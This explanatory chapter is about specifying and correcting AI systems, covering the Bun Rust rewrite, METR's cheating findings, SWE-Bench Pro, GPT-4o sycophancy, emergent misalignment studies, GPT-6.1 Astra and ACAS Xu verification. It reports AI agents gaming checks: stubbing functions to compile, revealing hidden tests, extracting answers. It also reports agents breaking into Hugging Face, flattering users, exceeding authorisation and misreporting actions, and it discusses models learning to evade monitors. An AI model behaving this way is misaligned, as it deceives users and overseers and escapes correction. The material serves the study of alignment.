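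Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in language-model use. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude ran at once. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent.

He had four things that together served as the specification:

- the old code, which the agents translated file by file, changing its behaviour as little as possible;
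- a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust, with a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory;
- the Rust compiler;
- Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they work on either version.

For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The first full draft did not compile, and fixing the tangled dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

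The tests were harder to satisfy with placeholders because they check Bun's behavior. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped. He reports that the agents did not delete any tests.

Even this test suite did not exactly match what people wanted. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and checked that it returned an error message instead of crashing. The Rust version failed this test because it used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, which was an improvement over the old version.

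The tests also missed faults, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke in it. In one, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded. Another came from a line that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the instruction inside that line's check, but Rust leaves both the check and the instruction out of the release version, so the fault did not appear in the version developers use for debugging.

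Sumner's team has fixed all 19. Although learned programs wrote this code, it is an ordinary program, so an engineer can trace a fault to a line and correct it without retraining anything.

There is some outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool. But as of 19 July, it was available on its own only as a test release.

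### When cheating counts as success

The agents that translated Bun worked under close supervision, but tests of language models on coding tasks usually rely on automatic scoring, which makes cheating harder to notice.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR says a model cheats if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's early submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

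The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. The table's second column applies each counting rule to ten invented attempts, with four genuine successes, three failures and three cases of cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
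| Left out | 4 of 7 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Too long for the test to measure reliably |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but this can underrate a model that could have solved the task properly. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from GPT-5.6 Sol's other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

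The model's weights did not change during these tests, so its cheating was behaviour it already had, whereas the boat's reward hacking developed as it learned. Training on tasks with automatic scores could produce such behaviour, but METR's measurements don't identify the cause. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Cheating of this kind can have consequences outside a test. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the test's scorer worked (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

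### Tests that reject correct answers

A coding benchmark can give a misleading score even when no model cheats. SWE-Bench Pro is a popular benchmark whose tasks come from the history of real software projects. A model reads a description of a new feature and must write code that passes tests it can't see. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

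In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests require details that the task description leaves out, so they fail correct solutions. Others check too little and pass incomplete solutions. Some descriptions omit requirements or point to the wrong behaviour.

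These faults both raise and lower scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because their tests checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

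In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older test with similar problems. OpenAI has now withdrawn that recommendation.

### Checking a result without its score

People can trust a high score more when it measures more of what they want, and when they can check the result in some other way.

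| Case | What raised the score | What the score could miss | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Hitting targets | Finishing the race | Watching the boat |
| Matrix multiplication | Fewer multiplications, with a correct answer | The number of additions | Working through the algebra |
| Kakeya sets | Small sets for many primes | Failure for other primes | A proof |
| Bun | Passing the old tests | Behaviour without a test | Reading the code and using the program |
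| GPT-5.6 Sol's coding tasks | Passing the tests | How the model passed them | Examining its attempts |

A poorly chosen score does little harm if the result is easy to check. Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see that it isn't racing. Checking Bun took much more work, and users still found faults afterwards. The matrix method can be checked completely, so it doesn't matter that a search found it.

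The check must also stay separate from the score. If developers train a model to avoid behaviour that a monitor flags as cheating, the model can score well by not cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, partly because OpenAI had not trained the model to keep its written reasoning free of signs of cheating. METR would be more worried by a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, because it might only have learned to avoid detection.

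## GPT-4o's flattery: changing the behaviour of a language model

Unlike a matrix method, which anyone can check with algebra, a chatbot's advice about someone's marriage cannot be judged by a formula. Developers of language models therefore combine several imperfect scores. In April 2025, a new combination made OpenAI's ChatGPT flatter its users.

### How people specify a language model

The network is first trained to predict the next word of a text. It gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to word fragments called tokens). The loss is −ln P, as for AlphaFold 2's distance predictions, but here P is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. In "The capital of France is Paris", giving "Paris" a higher probability lowers the loss. This stage teaches the network to continue any kind of text, including insults and bad advice, so it doesn't yet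 produce a helpful assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training. Developers first fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of ideal responses from people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate the model's responses to each prompt. These signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models' behaviour.

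The Model Spec, the closest thing ChatGPT has to a specification, explicitly discourages flattery, but the computer never executes it. Its principles affect the weights only through examples and ratings, so training produces a model that flatters users if the ratings favour flattery.

### What OpenAI changed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

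The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the mistake more simply as too much focus on short-term feedback.

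Harmless changes can add up. In an invented example, the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' approval give the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. Three changes each move 15% of the total weight from the main reward to the approval signals.

| Changes made | Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
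| Any one | 15% | 0.77 | 0.645 |
| All three | 45% | 0.71 | 0.735 |

A developer who tests the changes one at a time will find that the frank answer always scores higher than the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than 40% of the weight. A modest change in one weight can cause the same kind of reversal in Rosetta's energy function, making the wrong shape score best.

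OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives measurements that separate the effects of the changes.

### What the tests showed beforehand

Before the update's release, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

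OpenAI released the model because users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on users' preferences between answers, which are close to the signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in such a trial whether or not its answers were good. The testers' impressions depended less on the reward, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing them against favourable numbers.

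### No line to edit

When Sumner's team found faults in the translated version of Bun, they could trace each one to particular lines of code and change them. No line of code makes GPT-4o flatter people, so OpenAI responded in three other ways.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the text that the model receives before every conversation. This reduced much of the harm within hours without changing any weights. The next day, OpenAI started replacing the new model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also began revising its training to give more importance to users' long-term satisfaction.

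A programmer can often undo one change to a program and keep the rest. OpenAI had combined its changes to GPT-4o into one set of weights, so it could not remove only the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the finished model. Restoring the previous version removed the update's improvements along with its faults, and keeping some of the changes required retraining.

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". Most of the remedies OpenAI lists there concern its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement and the user trials look good.

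### The available corrections

Developers have more options than the three OpenAI used, and some are much more precise than others.

| Correction | What people change | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Low, because many behaviours share the same weights |
| Reward | Which answers score well, and by how much | Low, because the new score applies to every kind of answer in training |
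| Instructions | The text the model receives with a request | Moderate, since people can name one behaviour, but the model may ignore the instruction or overdo it |
| Output filter | A separate program that blocks or replaces answers | High for faults it recognises, but it misses the others and leaves the model as it was |
| Rollback | All the weights, back to an earlier version | Restores known behaviour, but keeps nothing from the update |
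| Internal representations | The numbers the network calculates as it answers | Can aim at one pattern, but the side effects are hard to foresee |

Filters work well for faults that are visible in the answer alone, such as a leaked password. Flattery is harder to filter, because "That's an excellent plan" is flattery only if the plan is bad. A filter would have to be a capable model to judge the plan.

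Steering is the usual way to change a model's internal representations. Researchers find a direction in the network's internal numbers that is associated with a behaviour, then add or subtract some of it while the model writes. This seems to be the closest equivalent to editing a line of code, but *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can cause harmful behaviour well beyond its target.

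### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The best-known evidence of such side effects comes from an experiment on training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions that had nothing to do with programming, compared with 0% for the original model. A co-author's talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, gives examples that include dangerous advice, admiration for Nazis and claims that AI should rule over people. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. (A model is misaligned when it acts against what people intend.)

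The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several controls:

- A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment.
- Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers to requests that explicitly asked for insecure code for teaching.
- A model trained on only 500 different examples showed little, so the effect depends on the amount of varied data.

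The teaching control is the most informative because its code was identical, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. The result seems to depend on what the examples imply about the writer. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code is behaving badly, while one that supplies it on request for a class is not. The training is again underspecified, because "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the examples but lead to different answers to a question about philosophy. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) turned this idea into a remedy. Asking for an unwanted trait in the training instructions can make the trait weaker later, when nobody asks for it.

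Ordinary users would probably have seen such behaviour less often than the 20% figure suggests, because Betley and colleagues' main test had only eight questions, chosen to bring it out. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates depend heavily on the questions, on the model that judges the answers and on the cut-off for a bad answer. They tested eight models on 3,202 items after fine-tuning on 13 data sets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong, for example in how often they deceived users or gave dangerous information. But the effect did not come from the test questions alone, since models trained on the same requests with good answers hardly changed.

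All of the original training examples were also bad. Betley told Claburn, a reporter at The Register, that the harmless examples in a carelessly checked data set would probably prevent the effect, though his team had not tested this carefully. A later experiment at OpenAI only partly supports this. With 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but for health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough.

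### A bad character, or nearby data?

That experiment comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced the effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They looked for the cause inside GPT-4o:

1. Use a second network to split the model's internal numbers into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text.
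2. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on the same questions, and pick the 1,000 features that became much more active.
3. Add each feature to the original model to see whether it becomes misaligned, and subtract it from the fine-tuned models to see whether they recover.
4. Read the texts that activate the most influential features.

The most influential feature responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". They suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text. Because playing a bad character makes insecure code more likely, they think fine-tuning on such code strengthens that character, which then affects answers to other questions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Adding one of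 these features could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Closer questions got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This pattern did not appear when the model was instructed to play an evil character. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, roughly halved the effect on average, although the content stayed the same.

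Their result shows that the effect is partly predictable before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning could predict its later scores. But the correlation of −0.73 comes from the network layer where it was strongest, and it is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. All this work began after Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident.

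The two explanations are partly compatible, since a bad character could come out more strongly for questions that resemble the training data. But they differ on how well a correction made for one misaligned model will work on others. If all misaligned models shared one bad character, the correction should work on all of them. When Li and colleagues took the direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same base model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased.

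### How easily the effect reverses

Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment with more training. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to go on writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated health advice seems to have reduced the spread of misalignment to other subjects more than it reduced the insecure coding itself.

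In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misaligned answers dropped sharply after forty safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They did not repeat Wang and colleagues' test, so it is unclear how much of the recovery in that test had a similar cause.

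The internal features may be more useful as a warning. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

### Ten failures, ten improvements

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that developers can correct such faults deliberately. In the study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain other models to correct ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts, leaks of private information and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

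The study scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test has closed (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75%, of the gap. The agents had to improve results on several tests at once, and the study combined these results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 75% of the gap on one test and 12% on another gets √(0.75 × 0.12), or 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 43.5%.

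Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them did better than the original models in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Results from optimising for only one test did not carry over, which fits what happened with the boat race and the thumbs-up reward.

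The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people proposed methods. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic also goes too far in its summary by claiming that the fixes did not reduce the models' other abilities. The study rejected a method only if a general skill fell by more than the test's margin of error, or roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these drops is conclusive alone, but if the methods had no real effect on this skill, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000, or somewhat higher because several of the cases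 used the same model. Even successful corrections therefore seem to have had a side effect, although a much milder one than Betley and colleagues found.

Most of these models were tiny by current standards, with 2 to 7 billion weights. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, before it had been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents were optimising for performance in the same kind of simulated conversation used for scoring.

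The study covers only faults that people can already measure. It would have been little help in April 2025, when OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Now that such tests exist, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) and Chen and colleagues have each reduced sycophancy with little human work.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had found faults in the model during its own tests. The model was meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It was worse in this respect than its predecessor.

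The same model had improved at another of OpenAI's aims, which was to finish tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the two aims, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Persistence is useful when an agent meets a confusing error message, but dangerous when it lacks permission to continue. In an ordinary program, a programmer would add a permission check without changing the rest of the code. Developers can put such checks around a model too, by withholding passwords or blocking tools, but they also need the model to recognise limits that nobody has coded.

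OpenAI still had to investigate what had caused the decline. The main progress since GPT-4o was in testing, since OpenAI found the fault before release and blocked the launch because of it. Anthropic's tests were less successful. After security incidents involving its own models, the company found that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe, and it could not identify a single root cause.

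### Grown, or under control?

People who study AI risk disagree about how much control developers have over such systems. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted. They argue that engineers understand the training procedure but not the billions of numbers it produces. Many different inner tendencies could lead to good behaviour in training, so a system may end up with aims its makers never intended, and these may only show when its circumstances change.

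Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued the opposite in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Parents and animal trainers can influence a brain only through rewards and what it sees and hears, while developers can read every weight in a network and adjust all of them at each step of training. Developers can also test copies of the system in any situation they like. If people manage to bring up decent children with much cruder tools, Belrose and Pope reason, they should find AI systems easier to control.

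Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how these faults arise. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o should not flatter people, then accidentally trained it to flatter them. Betley and colleagues did not expect that training a model on programming examples would lead it to praise Nazis. Both groups had full access to the training data, and OpenAI also had access to every weight, but this did not enable them to predict what would happen.

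Belrose and Pope have better evidence about correcting faults once people notice them. OpenAI restored GPT-4o's earlier behaviour in about a day, and nobody could reverse an employee's bad habit that quickly. Wang and colleagues could increase or decrease misalignment by changing one internal feature, and Chen and colleagues' agents reduced all ten of the failures they targeted. But people and animals are a low standard of comparison, since a language model can be easier to correct than a dog and still much harder to correct than a billing program.

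Emergent misalignment is not clear evidence for either side. Yudkowsky called it ["*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far"], in a comment quoted by Claburn, because it suggests that good qualities are becoming tangled together inside the model. If so, training a model to be good in one way should make it better in others, and the recovery after correct health advice fits this. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single tangle, since a correction taken from one misaligned model made another worse.

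The book is mainly about future systems that are much more capable than people and might hide their aims or resist correction. The experiments here can't show whether such systems could be corrected, because the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for and the models did not prevent retraining. It would be more informative to plant a fault that the correcting team doesn't know about, or to check whether a correction survives long training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections survive such training.

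## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a learned program will do

Developers found the faults in KataGo and GPT-4o by running the programs and watching what they did. Such testing can reveal faults but can't prove there are none. Aviation authorities want more than good test results before they allow a program to control part of an aircraft.

### Tracing every line

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. Jama Software's *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development*, a vendor's guide, explains how developers who follow it link each requirement to code and tests. For example, a high-level requirement might be to warn the crew if the aircraft is too close to the ground with its landing gear up. A low-level requirement might then be "if the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not down, turn on the warning". The developers link this to the code that implements it,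 and to tests with normal and faulty inputs. They also trace every line of code back to a requirement, to check that it has a purpose.

Tracing doesn't prove that a program is correct, but it helps people find the lines responsible for a fault.

The code that runs a neural network is short and easy to trace, since it mostly multiplies and adds. However, the same code can run any network with the same architecture, and the weights determine what the program does. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, because each one contributes a little to nearly every output. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that people usually can't break down a task that needs a neural network into low-level requirements either. For example, "recognise runway signs" is a clear request, but nobody can write the rules about pixels needed to carry it out.

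Developers have found ways around this for less critical systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have made a few learned programs fit the usual process, including one that classifies runway signs, up to the middle of its five levels of criticality. Above that level, the standard methods are not enough.

### Calculating the best advice

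ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal part uses seven inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading; the speeds of both aircraft; the time until they are no longer safely separated in height; and the previous advice. It then gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), or a strong left or right turn (3° per second).

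Engineers modelled how encounters develop and set penalties for collisions and needless alerts. A computer then calculated the advice with the lowest expected penalty, so the engineers did not have to write a rule for each situation. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 without a turn and 1 in 20,000 with one, the expected penalty is 10 for not turning and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for turning, so the system should advise a turn. If the chance is only 1 in 20,000 without a turn, the expected penalty for not turning is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so the system should not advise a turn. The computer calculates these penalties by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards, using the lowest expected penalties at each moment to calculate those one step earlier.

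This step involves no learning. It produces a table of scores, and anyone who disagrees with an entry can question the costs or the model used to compute it.

The table was too big for the computers on existing aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write that it originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it had scores for 120 million situations and took up over 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues thought a version under 120 megabytes would be small enough for older hardware.

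### Compressing the table

Learning was used only in the next step, when Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. The table gave the right answer for each of its 120 million situations, so they could check the networks on all of them. The correct output is unspecified only for situations that fall between the table's entries.

A network can get the scores nearly right and still give the wrong advice. If the two best scores in the table differ by 0.1, errors of 0.06 in opposite directions can reverse their order. With squared error as the loss, the network matched the table's turning advice only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by increasing the penalty for errors that make the best advice look worse or other advice look better.

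The researchers later replaced their single large network with 45 small ones, because the large one took 50 times as long to run as looking up the table. Each small network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together they take up about 2.4 megabytes. In 10 million simulated encounters, near-collisions occurred at a rate of 1.45 per 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 with the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

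Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, found much lower agreement when they compared five widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57–70% of the entries that call for a turn. Because most entries are "clear of conflict", an overall average would hide the low agreement on turns. Part of the gap may come from different versions of the tables, since Boniol and colleagues' tables have nearly 90 million situations for each previous piece of advice, many more than Julian and colleagues' table.

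### A proof by hand

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues developed a way to prove properties of such networks for every input in a range, and tried it on a prototype set of 45. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,300 weights. A unit adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Knowing which units are on reduces the whole network to simple weighted sums, and standard methods can then determine whether any input breaks a given inequality.

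An invented network with two units shows how this works. The input x is the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet, and the output y is the cost of advising "clear of conflict":

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is at least 1 whenever x is between 0 and 3. There are four combinations of on and off:

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible distances | Output |
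|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 to 2 | (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1 |
| On | Off | 2 to 3 | x − 1, which is 1 to 2 |
| Off | On | 0 to 1 | 2 − x, which is 1 to 2 |
| Off | Off | None, since x can't be both below 1 and above 2 | |

The output is never below 1, so the property holds. Four checks cover infinitely many distances, which testing one distance at a time could not do. But if retraining changed the 2 in h₂ to 1.9, the output at x = 1.5 would be 0.9, and the property would be false.

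With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them in two ways:

- **It calculates limits on each unit's sum.** If the property above concerned only distances from 2.5 to 3, h₁ would always be on and h₂ always off, so there would be nothing to split.
- **It delays splitting.** It first searches for an input that breaks the property while letting some units violate the on-off rule, then corrects these units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after it has had to correct that unit several times.

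Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every network.

### What Reluplex proved

One of the ten properties they checked is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the situation is:

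- distance: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4° of straight ahead
- heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft: ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, or almost exactly opposite
- speeds: at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder

These networks give the lowest score to the advice they recommend, so Reluplex searched these ranges for an input where "clear of conflict" scores lowest. It found none in any of the 42 networks checked, and took about 11 minutes per network.

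| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| The same | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 |
| Intruder ahead, approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
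| Intruder nearby, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| Distant intruder (two versions) | "Clear of conflict" | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed |

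Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. In those cases the stated property was stricter than necessary. The failure in the last row was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table, and the team planned to correct this by retraining.

### What a proof covers

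A proof of this kind covers only the stated property, on the stated inputs, for one exact set of weights. The proof of the head-on property does not cover an intruder 1,900 feet away, and anyone who retrains the network has to prove the property again.

The property is also much weaker than it sounds, because proving it rules out one absurd piece of advice without showing that the aircraft will avoid a collision. At the lowest speeds the property allows, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, which is too soon for a turn of 3° per second to prevent a collision.

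In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters instead of single outputs. They started from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to find earlier situations in which following the networks' advice leads to one of these. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, headings and speeds to a limited set of values. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the aircraft collide when following the advice of the original, unrounded networks. They could guarantee safety only for a rounded version of the system, with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

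The proof also depends on the program that produces it. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks keep the rounding errors small but do not strictly guarantee a correct result.

The stated property can also conflict with the system's design. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the tables, four failed for at least one kind of previous advice. For instance, the table doesn't always advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left and the previous advice was already a right turn. Katz and colleagues had proved this property only for a network used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict", and the table also satisfies it in that case. Their proof was sound, but the property might not hold for the other networks.

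### Larger networks and vaguer properties

Earlier tools designed for neural networks could handle only about 20 hidden units, so handling 300 was a large advance in 2017. The field now has an annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of test problems. But proofs still become harder as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance in which no tool could both settle every question and scale to large networks. Even the small models that Chen and colleagues' agents retrained have at least 2 billion weights, about 150,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

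Even with faster tools, engineers would still have to write the property they want to prove as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. Writing the formula is easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs include distances and speeds, and the table defines the right advice. It is much harder for "folds correctly" because a new protein has no known structure to compare the prediction with. Anfinsen's lowest-energy rule defines the answer, but proving that a shape obeys it would mean ruling out every other possible shape. "No two atoms overlap" is easy to state, but many wrong structures satisfy it.

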